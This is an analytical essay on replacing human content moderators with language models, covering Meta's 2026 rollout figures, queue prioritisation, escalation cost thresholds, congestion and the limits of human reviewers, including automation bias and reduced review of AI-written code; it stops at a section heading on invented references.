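In March 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors for enforcement (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied Meta's moderators. Meta said people would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

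Meta said that its software caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. This is hard to interpret because the software and the teams may not have examined the same material. If they did, the teams had found at most half of the violations. Meta also said that its software stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, but software can catch more just by checking far more accounts than people can. A higher catch may therefore reflect wider coverage as well as better judgment.

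In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that Meta was quickly replacing human reviewers with language models. According to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, the models had already replaced about half of all human review requests, and Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder dates the replacement to 2025, while a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), dates it to 2026 and notes that the Financial Times report relied on four unnamed people. The plan could save billions of dollars a year, but Meta said its aim was quality. It said its tests since March showed that language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

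A 10% gain is much smaller than the doubling that Meta announced for sexual solicitation, so that category was evidently not typical. Meta did not give the underlying error rates or define an error. If human reviewers were wrong 10% of the time, 13% fewer errors would mean an error rate of 8.7%, and if they were wrong 2% of the time, 1.7%. Meta says it compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. If those reviewers' verdicts were the standard of correctness, no system could beat them, so the "humans" in the 13% figure are presumably ordinary reviewers.

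The figure may also apply to a model that Meta no longer uses. The Decoder reports that Meta had been moderating with Google's Gemini and told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. At Pinterest, recall differed between models by more than ten percent, which is why Dobi and colleagues insist on retesting at every update.

In November 2026, some Meta employees told The Guardian that AI tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and removed legitimate posts. They also said layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes one employee from that report as saying, "It's been really a mess." Another said it had become much harder for users with complicated cases to reach anyone who could help.

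Meta replied that its rules are the same for everyone and that claims of political bias are baseless. It repeated the figures of 13% and 10% and added that users can appeal.

The employees' account is good evidence that particular failures happened and that correcting them became harder. It's weaker evidence of how often they happened, since staff hear mostly about the cases that go wrong. Meta also cut its teams while it expanded the software, so a user's worse experience could come from more wrong decisions, fewer people to reverse them, or both.

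The Guardian's report also cited Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. The group recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. These counts can't be used to calculate an error rate, which is the number of wrongful takedowns divided by the number of all takedowns. They include only cases that reached the group, and Meta may have been right about some of them.

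Even the increase doesn't necessarily mean that Meta made more mistakes. Suppose it wrongly took down 20,000 accounts in every half-year. If 0.5% of their owners contacted the group in 2025 and 3.3% did so in 2026, perhaps because more people had heard of it, the count would rise about as much as it did. To find out whether wrongful takedowns increased, somebody would have to re-judge a random sample of takedowns, and only Meta has the records to do that.

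### What an average can hide

Meta's figures and its employees' complaints could both be accurate. We can see how by comparing the error rates in an invented example where 90% of reviews are easy and 10% are hard.

| | Easy reviews | Hard reviews | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |
| Language model | 0.5% | 28.5% | 3.3% |

The model makes 13% fewer errors overall but is wrong over 40% more often on the hard reviews. Employees who deal with satire, local slang or disputed accounts would mainly see the increase in errors.

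Tests of language models have found gaps of this kind. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that even models with reasonable average accuracy at recognising reclaimed slurs tended to treat them as hateful. *Safety-Flag* found that GPT-5.4-mini had a competitive overall score but left nearly a fifth of harmful content unflagged.

In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages. But they warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and urged Meta to publish test results showing how its models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Results for each group would show whether the average hides a pattern like the one in the table.

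Comparisons also become less reliable once a model has taken over some of the work. If an operator gives the easy items to a model and leaves the hard ones to people, the people's error rate will rise even if their judgment is as good as before. In the example, it would rise from 3.8% to 20%. A manager who then compared the two error rates would see people making errors 40 times as often as the model, and might give the model the hard items too, on which it does worse. A fair comparison requires both to review the same random sample of items.

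### Learning from past human decisions

Meta trains its moderation models on past decisions by its human reviewers, according to The Decoder. A model can outperform the people it learned from. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right about 97% of the time. A model that learns the usual verdict on each kind of post can benefit in the same way, because lapses of attention mostly average out.

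Mistakes that most reviewers share don't cancel out. If most reviewers misread a phrase in a dialect they don't speak, their usual verdict will be wrong, and a model trained on their verdicts will learn the mistake. A test that uses the same reviewers' verdicts as its answer key will then count the model's mistake as correct.

Unflagged items can pass on errors too. In the Bluesky study, coauthors reviewed the 1,000 unlabelled posts most similar to those the platform had labelled harmful, and judged 35% of them to be bad. A developer who trained a model on Bluesky's records and treated every unlabelled post as acceptable would teach the model to repeat those misses.

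Past decisions can still guide a model well. In the same study, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.59 on random posts when given earlier decisions as examples, compared with 0.60 when given the written policy, although using the examples took about three times as much money and time. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a method for deciding new items by comparing them with a library of past cases. Its results still depend on how accurate, complete, balanced and recent those cases are.

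Keeping the cases recent becomes harder when people make fewer decisions. Meta changed its rules in January 2025, so many of its older decisions were based on rules that no longer exist. For an AI developer, each new model also writes differently and can do new things, so decisions about its predecessor's output may be a poor guide. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that because AI "can only look backward", communities still need people to deliberate, hear appeals and interpret their changing values. A written policy can cover some new cases without precedent, but somebody has to notice the new case and write the rule. An operator that replaces most of its reviewers therefore needs to keep enough of them to make new decisions, including on items the model classifies with high confidence.

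### Costs that a price per item leaves out

Zefr calculated the human cost by multiplying review time by an hourly rate. That leaves out recruitment, training, management, breaks and the senior colleague who checked the work. If reviewers spend five hours of an eight-hour paid day on items, the wage cost per item is 60% higher than a calculation based only on review time. The models' prices cover computing but also leave out staff, such as those who write instructions and prepare test answers. Pinterest, for example, still sends a random part of each day's sample to people to check the model's labels.

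Neither price includes psychological harm. According to Techopedia, constant exposure to graphic material has been linked to high rates of post-traumatic stress disorder and burnout among moderators, and companies including Meta have faced lawsuits and paid settlements. Employers pay for some of this harm later through sick leave, turnover and legal claims, but reviewers bear much of it themselves.

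When wages are low, a company that compares only prices may choose human review despite the harm to reviewers. Harrison Dupré writes that Meta cut costs by outsourcing moderation to Kenya, where its partner Sama paid its staff very little. At an illustrative $5 an hour, a ten-second review by a person costs 1.4 cents, which is less than a review by GPT-6 Astra. That person would see the same disturbing pictures as a reviewer paid $20 an hour.

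Using a language model to filter items before human review can expose each reviewer to more harmful material. In the invented service, a person who spends ten seconds on each of the first filter's flags reviews 2,880 items in an eight-hour shift, of which about 250 are bad. If an LLM reviewer first removes most of the false alarms, 64% of the remaining items are bad, so the person sees about 1,850 bad items in the same shift. The service needs only 49 reviewers instead of 380, but those 49 still see 90,250 of the 95,000 bad outputs.

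To reduce the total, the operator has to let the model make some final decisions alone. In its announcement, Meta lists repetitive reviews of graphic content among the work it considers better suited to technology. This is a reasonable place to start, because the violations are often obvious enough for a model to judge well and viewing them harms people most. The case for relying on the model alone is weaker for a wrong dose or a veiled threat, because models are more likely to miss these and people can usually read them without distress.

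## Deciding what human reviewers see

In the invented service, the LLM reviewer flags 140,200 outputs a day, of which 90,250 are bad. Many of the flagged outputs are borderline, so we assume a person needs a minute for each instead of the ten seconds assumed earlier. A person who reviews for seven hours a day can then read 420 outputs, so the service needs 334 reviewers to confirm every flag. If it has only 200, they read 84,000 outputs a day and leave 56,200 unread.

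The service still has to decide what to do with the outputs that nobody reads. If they are a random selection, releasing them all exposes users to about 36,200 bad outputs, and blocking them all withholds about 20,000 acceptable ones. Choosing more carefully which outputs people read can reduce the damage without adding staff.

### Four ways to order the queue

The outputs below are invented examples. Severity is the harm to one reader, on a scale where a rude remark is 1. Expected harm is the chance that the output is bad, multiplied by its severity and by the number of people who have yet to read it.

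| Output in the queue | Hours waiting | Chance it is bad | Severity | Readers to come | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude limerick about a colleague | 9 | 0.70 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Paragraph of racial slurs | 3 | 0.98 | 10 | 2 | 19.6 |
| Satirical speech by a politician | 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Leaflet with a doubtful dose, for a clinic's website | 1 | 0.30 | 50 | 400 | 6,000 |

The next free reviewer gets the limerick if the service sends the oldest item first, the slurs if it sends the highest-scoring item, the speech if it sends the most uncertain item, and the leaflet if it sends the item with the greatest expected harm.

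Reviewing the oldest items first is simple, and every item gets reviewed as long as the team can keep up. But with 56,200 items left over each day, the backlog reaches 562,000 after ten days, and a new item then waits almost a week.

Reviewing the outputs with the highest risk scores first finds the most bad outputs per hour, but many of them are so obvious that software could have blocked them without human review. This order is the worst choice if the service already blocks every flagged output until a person clears it. Review can then help only by releasing acceptable outputs, and those with the highest scores are the least likely to be acceptable.

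Reviewing the most uncertain outputs first gives people the items on which they are most likely to change the decision. This is the right order if a miss and a false alarm do equal harm. Otherwise, reviews are most valuable near the flagging threshold derived earlier, where blocking an output and releasing it cause the same average harm. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, that threshold is at about a 1% probability that the output is harmful, rather than 50%, so people checking for serious harms should read outputs that are probably fine.

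Ranking by expected harm accounts for severity and reach, but it depends on forecasts. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025), a mathematical study of review queues, points out that the harm from leaving a post in the queue depends on its view count, which is uncertain. The operator should also divide expected harm by review time, since five one-minute reviews may prevent more harm than one five-minute review. A private chatbot reply nearly always reaches only one person, so the ranking of these replies depends mostly on how severe the operator judges each kind of harm to be.

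Tonneau and colleagues tested a similar ranking in their simulation of Twitter, combining each tweet's predicted hatefulness with its engagement in the first ten minutes. About half of the hateful tweets fell in the top 3.2% of hatefulness scores, so a classifier too inaccurate to remove tweets on its own could still direct reviewers well. But the reported number of moderators would have prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate, on average across six languages. In practice, Twitter was no more likely to remove violent hate than other hate and, if anything, was less likely to remove hateful tweets with more engagement.

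Moderators who choose for themselves what to review next also work in different orders. *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (2025), a study of Reddit's moderation queue, found that some work straight through the list while others sort it or pick items by type. One moderator put reports from members first because "Humans are always a priority over machines". How well putting these reports first works depends on their quality, and about 90% of the reports in one Google queue, described below, were wrong.

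It also matters whether the reviewer can fix the problem. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, ranked 720 AI answers, half of them wrong, for reviewers who had time to check only 144. One ranking used only the estimated chance of error. The other multiplied this chance by the error's impact and by how easily a reviewer could correct it from the available evidence. Almost all the answers selected by each ranking were wrong, but reviewers could correct only about 43 of them from the evidence with the first ranking, compared with 102 with the second.

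The second ranking found nearly all the altered numbers but none of the answers that exaggerated the scope of a finding, and the errors it left unread were more severe overall. The researchers, who work at the Korean company Tynapse, created the errors and decided how much impact each type had and how easy it was to correct, so the test provides little evidence of how often real reviewers could make such corrections. Their measure also doesn't count the benefit of blocking a wrong answer that nobody can correct.

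### When a review is worth its cost

The operator also has to decide which items should enter the queue at all. Let e be the chance that the model's verdict is wrong, C the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. Trusting the model costs eC on average. Escalating the item, which means passing it to a person, costs R if the person always gets it right. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when

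e × C > R, or e > R / C

A one-minute review costs 33 cents at $20 an hour. If an error costs $10, the operator should send an output to a reviewer whenever the model has more than a 3.3% chance of being wrong. If an error costs 50 cents, the threshold is 67%. Because reviewers also make mistakes, the operator should strictly compare these thresholds with how much a review would lower the chance of error, rather than with the model's chance of being wrong.

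This reasoning is much older than language models. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) traces the option of declining to classify an item, for a fixed penalty, to work by Chow in 1957 and 1970.

A fixed review cost, R, is realistic only when a reviewer is free. When the queue is full, reviewing one item leaves another unread, so R must also include the harm that reviewing the other item would have prevented. In the invented service, the operator would have to raise R until only 84,000 items a day passed the test.

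### Zefr's escalation model

To use the rule, an operator needs an estimate of e. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Zefr, trained a small statistical model to predict when an LLM reviewer is wrong. The LLM reviewer had to answer each question with a single digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 for inconclusive evidence or 3 for an inconclusive definition.

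The statistical model's inputs included the highest probability that the LLM reviewer assigned to any answer, the gap between its top two probabilities and the spread of the probabilities. They also included the LLM reviewer's stated confidence, from 0 to 100, and whether it had answered 2 or 3. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the LLM reviewer more confident without making its confidence more reliable, so the researchers left reasoning out of their reported results.

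Separate flags for missing evidence and unclear policy let the operator respond differently to each. If a video's transcript is missing, the case can go to a senior reviewer. If the policy doesn't cover the case, it can go to whoever writes the policy, whose answer will also settle later cases. Removing the flags raised costs, most visibly for two Gemini models. But the LLM reviewers used the flags in fewer than 5% of cases, and the test described earlier suggests that models often fail to detect missing context.

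The researchers tested the method on about 900 moderation judgments of English texts, of which the LLM reviewer had got 150 wrong. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite:

| Method | Reported expected cost | Items escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Always trust the model | $127 | 0 |
| Best single signal | $122 | 315 |
| Combined signals | $77 | 227 |

For GPT-4o-mini, combining signals lowered the reported cost from $132 to $38. Results on Zefr's 1,500 videos were less consistent. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cost fell from $51 to $40, which was only $2 less than the cost of always trusting the model.

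The cost formula appears to count the benefit of a caught error twice. It adds the cost of every error the system misses and subtracts the cost of every error a reviewer catches, but catching an error already avoids the added cost of missing it.

Let e be the chance that the model is wrong, C the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. Under the formula used by Bachar and colleagues, trusting the model costs eC and escalating costs R − eC, so escalating costs less when e is greater than R / 2C. This is half the threshold of the plain rule, which escalates when eC is greater than R. Bachar and colleagues set R at 0.64 times C, so their formula favours escalation when the model has more than a 32% chance of being wrong, compared with 64% under the plain rule.

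The correction also changes the reported savings. If 150 errors cost $127, each error costs about 85 cents and each review about 54 cents. The 227 reviews alone would cost about $123, so the total can't be $77. The published scores imply that the system missed about 40 to 50 errors, which would bring the total to roughly $160. The best single signal would cost roughly $200. Combining signals is still cheaper than using one, but at these prices always trusting the model is cheaper than either, at $127. Slightly under half of the escalated verdicts were wrong, which justifies escalation at a threshold of 32% but not at 64%.

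The researchers say that varying the ratio of review cost to error cost doesn't change the overall pattern. Their table for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lists relative costs of 187, 77 and 285 at ratios of 0.4, 0.64 and 0.9. Under their formula, the cost can only rise with the ratio, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

Escalation could still be worthwhile if errors cost more. Bachar and colleagues based the cost of an error on the business a company loses when customers leave, which may be far less than the harm to a person who takes the wrong dose. If each error cost $10, spending $123 on reviews to catch about 100 of them would prevent about $1,000 in losses.

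### Why confident mistakes don't reach a person

Escalation based on a model's uncertainty cannot catch an error that the model makes confidently. If the LLM reviewer estimates a 99% chance that a leaflet with a wrong dose is acceptable, the estimated e is 1%, and a rule with a 3.3% threshold doesn't escalate the leaflet. In the invented service, none of the 9,750 bad outputs that the two checks miss each day enters the queue, so even a full team of 334 reviewers wouldn't see them.

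Accurate confidence scores don't solve the problem. If a model is right on 99% of the verdicts it makes with 99% confidence, 10,000 of every million such verdicts are wrong. The 3.3% threshold sends none of the million verdicts to a person, and a threshold just below 1% sends all of them.

A human reviewer will see a confident mistake only if something other than the model's confidence sends it to review. A user might complain, a second model might give a different answer, or a rule might send every medicine leaflet to a pharmacist. An operator can also send reviewers a random sample, which doesn't require anyone to notice or predict the error. But the 9,750 missed outputs are only about one in 10,000 of those the two checks let through, so a reviewer who read 420 random outputs a day would find one about every 24 days.

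### How congestion causes delay

Queues can become slow even when a team has enough capacity on average. In the simplest model, items arrive at random and a single reviewer handles them one at a time, taking a varying amount of time over each. The average time from an item's arrival to its verdict is

time in hours = 1 / (capacity per hour − arrivals per hour)

If reviewers can handle 100 items an hour, the average delay is 6 minutes when 90 items arrive an hour and 60 minutes when 99 arrive. A 10% rise in arrivals makes the delay ten times as long. Reviewers can't use a quiet period to read items that haven't arrived yet, and when nearly all their time is in use, they have little left to catch up after a busy period.

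*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) found the same effect in a simulated change to Facebook's review teams. Moving one queue to a team in Texas raised the share of reviewers' available time spent on items from 96.4% to 99.6%, but the average time to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 22 minutes).

The 334 reviewers calculated for the invented service are therefore too few. They can read 140,280 items a day, only 80 more than arrive. If one busy day brings 1% more items than usual, the team will need over two weeks to clear the excess. Keeping reviewers busy only 90% of the time would require 371 people. A large team sharing one queue has shorter delays than the single-reviewer formula predicts, but it still needs spare capacity.

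### Balancing errors, delay and learning

Lykouris and Weng build congestion into the decision to escalate. In their model, software first keeps or removes each post, then decides whether to send it to a person. Their method balances three kinds of loss:

- **Errors on unreviewed posts.** The software sees only certain features of a post, so it must treat posts with the same features alike, even if one is harmful and another isn't.
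- **Delay.** A wrong decision stands while the post waits for review, and each post added to the queue makes others wait longer.
- **Learning only from reviewed posts.** Reviewers' verdicts train the software, but only on posts that it sent them. If it never escalates a certain kind of veiled threat, it gets no labels that could correct its mistake.

Platforms commonly set two fixed thresholds for a post's average harmfulness. They remove posts above the higher threshold, keep those below the lower one and send the rest to human reviewers. Lykouris and Weng argue that this wastes reviewers' time in quiet periods and creates long queues in busy ones. It also relies only on the average, but the harmfulness of some posts with a clearly good or bad average varies enough that they are more worth reviewing than borderline ones.

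Their rule sends a post to human reviewers when the expected harm from leaving it to the software, over the time the post stays visible, exceeds a penalty for congestion. The penalty grows with the number of similar posts already waiting, so the system escalates minor doubts when reviewers are free and only serious ones when they are busy. To help the software learn, the method also reserves one priority place in the queue for a post of a kind the software can't yet classify reliably.

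Lykouris and Weng prove that, when the typical harm of each kind of post is already known, their method's loss beyond an idealised benchmark grows at most with the square root of the longest time that posts stay visible. If posts stay visible 100 times as long, that limit rises tenfold, while the corresponding loss from relying only on software or only on people can rise a hundredfold. In their simulations, the method also did better than rules that ignore congestion. These results assume that reviewers never make mistakes, and the researchers didn't test the method on a live platform.

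The balance is different for private chatbot replies. The user has usually read the reply before anyone can review it, so using the review to improve the software matters more than avoiding a short delay.

### Facebook's queue simulator

Facebook built a simulator, QUEST, to test staffing and queue decisions before making them. Live experiments were difficult because reviewers worked on several queues, so changing one queue affected the others, and because hiring decisions were hard to reverse. QUEST replayed past review jobs using reviewers' schedules and skills, the time each job took, and the growth in each post's views. Managers could use it to decide how many reviewers to assign to each queue, which classifier scores should trigger a human review, and how to order items within and between queues.

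One of its measures was "review value", the number of bad experiences a review prevents relative to the effort it takes. A simple version uses predicted views, severity and review time, much like expected harm per minute. Another priority formula started with the predicted chance that an item would need urgent escalation and added a bonus that grew as the item waited. A larger bonus reduced missed deadlines but made urgent items wait longer.

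Dividing reviewers between queues involved a similar tradeoff. Makhijani and colleagues compared ranking the queues strictly with giving each group of queues a fixed share of the work. The strict ranking produced more review value when reviewers were scarce, but fixed shares did better with more reviewers. A strict ranking can also leave the lowest queue with no reviewers. The team disguised the company's figures in its charts, so the charts show only the direction of these effects.

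Different languages often have separate review queues, and dividing staff poorly between them can leave some languages with almost no protection. In the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, the reported staffing levels meaningfully reduced exposure to hate in English, French and German, but left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese effectively unmoderated.

### Using a model to shorten the queue

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways Google tried using a language model to help its reviewers. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the team used PaLM 2, which Google has long since replaced.

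In the first pilot, the model judged 2,700 items from a queue of English-language user reports over 30 days, without affecting any decisions. People found about 90% of the reports in this queue to be wrong. The model could have removed 41.5% of the items from the queue while sending reviewers 95.1% of the violations. If 270 of the 2,700 items were violations, it would have removed about 1,120 items, including about 13 violations.

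The invented service would gain less from this approach because only 36% of its queue is acceptable. Even a perfect filter could remove at most 49,950 items, leaving 90,250, which is still too many for 200 reviewers. So the service would have to let software block some of the most obvious violations without human review.

The second pilot highlighted words that the model marked as relevant to its verdict. Reviewers' recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, with no significant change in review time. Thomas and colleagues compared more than 500 items from two weeks with highlighting to more than 500 from the previous two weeks. The reviewers were the same in both periods and had volunteered. There was no control group working at the same time, so other changes between the two periods could explain part of the improvement. The researchers also warn that this kind of help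 could bias people towards agreeing with the model.

These measures may not be enough if the number of outputs keeps growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical study of human review of AI output, proves that reviewers eventually fall behind if the workload grows by a constant percentage while capacity grows by a constant amount. Suppose the invented service starts with 371 reviewers and hires 20 more each month, while its workload grows by 5% a month. The team falls behind in month 14. Doubling the initial staff delays this only to month 28, but halving the workload's growth rate delays it to month 66.

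*Flow-by-Flow* recommends limiting how much material enters review. People who want to exceed the normal limit would pay a cost, tied to their identity, for each submission. An AI developer could similarly limit how many outputs each account can generate.

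## What human reviewers miss

Even when a well-ordered queue gives reviewers the right outputs, they can read a bad output and still approve it. Training only partly prevents this. People overlook rare errors, lose concentration, defer to a verdict software has already given, and disagree about how a rule applies to borderline cases.

### Rare errors

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for a target in simulated airport baggage screening, and varied how often a target was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

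Someone who has seen 100 harmless bags in a row has learned that "nothing here" is nearly always the right answer, and may give it too soon. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that people can get into the habit of responding that the target is absent. In the two-curve model used earlier for filters, such a person has raised their threshold for reporting a target. If this shift explained the whole increase in misses, it would be about 0.95 standard deviations. A higher threshold also produces fewer false alarms, so a reviewer who misses more may look more careful.

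Other researchers have found the same effect with letters, road hazards, mammograms and skin lesions. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it also affects professionals, including radiologists and American airport screeners. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Rarity explains only part of these rates, because the targets are also hard to see.

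Rates of harm in AI output can be as low as in medical screening. About three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, while one in 1,000 of the invented service's outputs is bad. But these experiments all come from laboratories, medicine, driving and airport security. Reading a paragraph is a different task from searching a picture for a knife, so the effect in moderation could be larger or smaller.

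This effect should matter least in a queue where violations are common. After two automated checks, 64% of the items that reach the invented service's reviewers are bad, so the reviewers expect to find something. It should matter more in spot checks of the outputs that the filters let through, which a reviewer could read for weeks without finding a bad one.

Most AI-written code and documents are good, so reviewers are looking for rare flaws. Suppose a developer reviews 1,000 AI-written changes to a program, ten of which contain a serious flaw. At the miss rate measured in the laboratory for 1% prevalence, she would miss three. If she is the last reviewer before release, all three reach users.

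Reviewers can miss a rare kind of error even when their queue contains many errors of other kinds. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that when people searched for targets that differed in both frequency and reward, frequency influenced their performance more. A reviewer who mostly sees slurs and fake bank e-mails may therefore be poorly prepared to spot the one leaflet with a wrong dose, even if the operator has stressed that wrong doses matter most.

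### Lapses of attention

Psychologists have studied sustained attention since the Second World War, when radar operators had to watch for faint and infrequent signals. In the classic experiments, people detected fewer signals as the watch went on, and the decline often appeared within the first half hour.

Those results don't transfer directly to a moderator's shift. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, people in vigilance experiments look for signals that appear only briefly. A screener's image and a moderator's text stay in view until the reviewer moves on. A moderator who loses concentration for ten seconds can reread the paragraph if he notices the lapse and has time.

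Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to screening in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials, and measured how often the participants' minds wandered. They conclude that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets. If that holds for moderation, rarity and fatigue are partly the same problem, because reviewers who almost never find anything have little to hold their attention. But this too was a laboratory search task, so it doesn't show how much worse a moderator becomes by the seventh hour of a shift.

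### Deferring to the software's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Researchers isolate it by giving people a wrong suggestion on some items and comparing their answers with those of people who received no suggestion. Much of this work comes from aviation and medicine.

The effect of the bias depends on the software's verdict. In the invented service, people see only outputs that the LLM reviewer has flagged, of which 49,950 a day are acceptable. Suppose the service has enough reviewers to read every flagged output, and that judging for themselves they would release 90% of the acceptable ones, or about 45,000. If they accept the flag without real thought on a third of the items, they release about 30,000, so the bias mainly makes them block acceptable outputs. When the software has instead approved a piece of code or a medical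 summary, the bias makes reviewers more likely to miss its faults.

Evidence from moderation is limited. In Google's pilot, described earlier, reviewers did better when a model highlighted relevant words, though the researchers warned that such help could bias people towards agreeing with the model. Both effects can occur together, because hints that are usually right will improve reviewers' average performance even if they make reviewers worse on the items where the hints are wrong, which are the only items where a human check adds anything.

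In software projects, a colleague normally reviews proposed changes, called "pull requests", before merging them into the program. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI help closed without any explicit review. Reviewers approved AI-assisted requests from contributors with little ownership of the code faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work. This resembles automation bias, but the tasks may also have been smaller or safer. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to give reviewers the same code with and without the machine's approval.

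### Disagreement on borderline cases

The clearest evidence on disagreement comes from moderation. Tonneau's trained native speakers agreed only moderately on what counted as hate speech, whereas the annotators in *Beyond the Explicit* agreed well after three rounds of joint training. Training therefore helps, but competent people still disagree on some items.

Let q be the share of qualified reviewers who would call an item bad. Two reviewers chosen at random disagree with probability

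2q(1 − q)

Two reviewers disagree 9.5% of the time on an item that 95% of reviewers would call bad, and half the time on an item that only half would. Adding a third reviewer doesn't help much with close cases. If 60% of reviewers would call an item bad, a majority of three calls it bad about 65% of the time, so a different panel would often reach a different verdict. A clearer rule would help the operator more than another reviewer in these cases.

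A queue that sends reviewers the most uncertain items gives them many of the cases they are least likely to agree on. Some of what a manager counts as reviewer error in these cases is caused by an unclear policy.

Even a single expert can change his mind about whether a bug is a security vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, describes confirming a vulnerability in curl, a widely used data transfer program whose development he has led for almost 30 years, and then retracting it as "just a bug".

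Later that year, curl enrolled in an Anthropic service that uses AI to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the first scan reported 45. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected three as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong and, if followed, would have introduced the flaw it warned about. The maintainers therefore agreed that 41 of the 45 reports identified something to fix, but they considered most of the problems less serious than the scanner's reports did. They were also raising their standard for the lowest severity level at the time, so they might have accepted more as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

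### When output doubles and review doesn't

These weaknesses matter more when each reviewer has more to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence. It studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, though the throughput figures use only the 564 developers who were active in at least three months.

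| | Before the push | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level overall, but the team's main estimate of the increase associated with each developer's own AI use is 1.46 times. The company was an unusually favourable setting, with many new code repositories and no limit on spending for AI tools.

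Pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load about doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

The percentages understate the increase in code that no human reviewed, because the number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests the company handled before the push, 11 got no human review. Afterward it handled 310, and about 99 of them (32%) got none, nine times as many. The number that received a human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so the total amount of careful review grew, but a much larger share of the code went without it.

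The merge rate fell slightly, and He and colleagues call it essentially flat. The additional work therefore didn't pile up unmerged, but this doesn't show that the work was good, because reviewers who approve everything also produce a high merge rate.

Reverts are more informative, because a team reverts a change when it discovers a problem after merging. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. These results are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

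The revert rate is much weaker evidence about subtle errors, because a team reverts a change only if someone notices the fault. Suppose 400 of every 10,000 changes are flawed, reviewers catch half of them, and the team later reverts a tenth of the flawed changes that get through. That makes 20 reverts, or 0.2% of changes. If reviewers then catch only a quarter, 300 flawed changes get through instead of 200, but reverts rise only to 0.3%. A shift in the kinds of changes people make could easily hide that difference. At 3.1 times the volume and the same lower catch rate, 930 flawed changes would get through.

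The researchers raise similar doubts, noting that their measures miss outages, slow-developing maintenance problems and undiscovered defects. Bug-fix requests per developer grew 2.6-fold while all requests grew 1.8-fold, but the researchers can't tell whether the additional fixes addressed old defects or new ones.

Requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge than other requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They were also no less likely to receive a human review. The decline in scrutiny therefore seems to come more from the total load, which affects all code, than from greater trust in AI-written code.

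*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors whose work gets little review account for much of the gap. The review rate for work by people the study calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%, or to about 40% in repositories that were active throughout. But the rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before they had AI agents, so their work already received less review than other people's.

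### Invented references at NeurIPS

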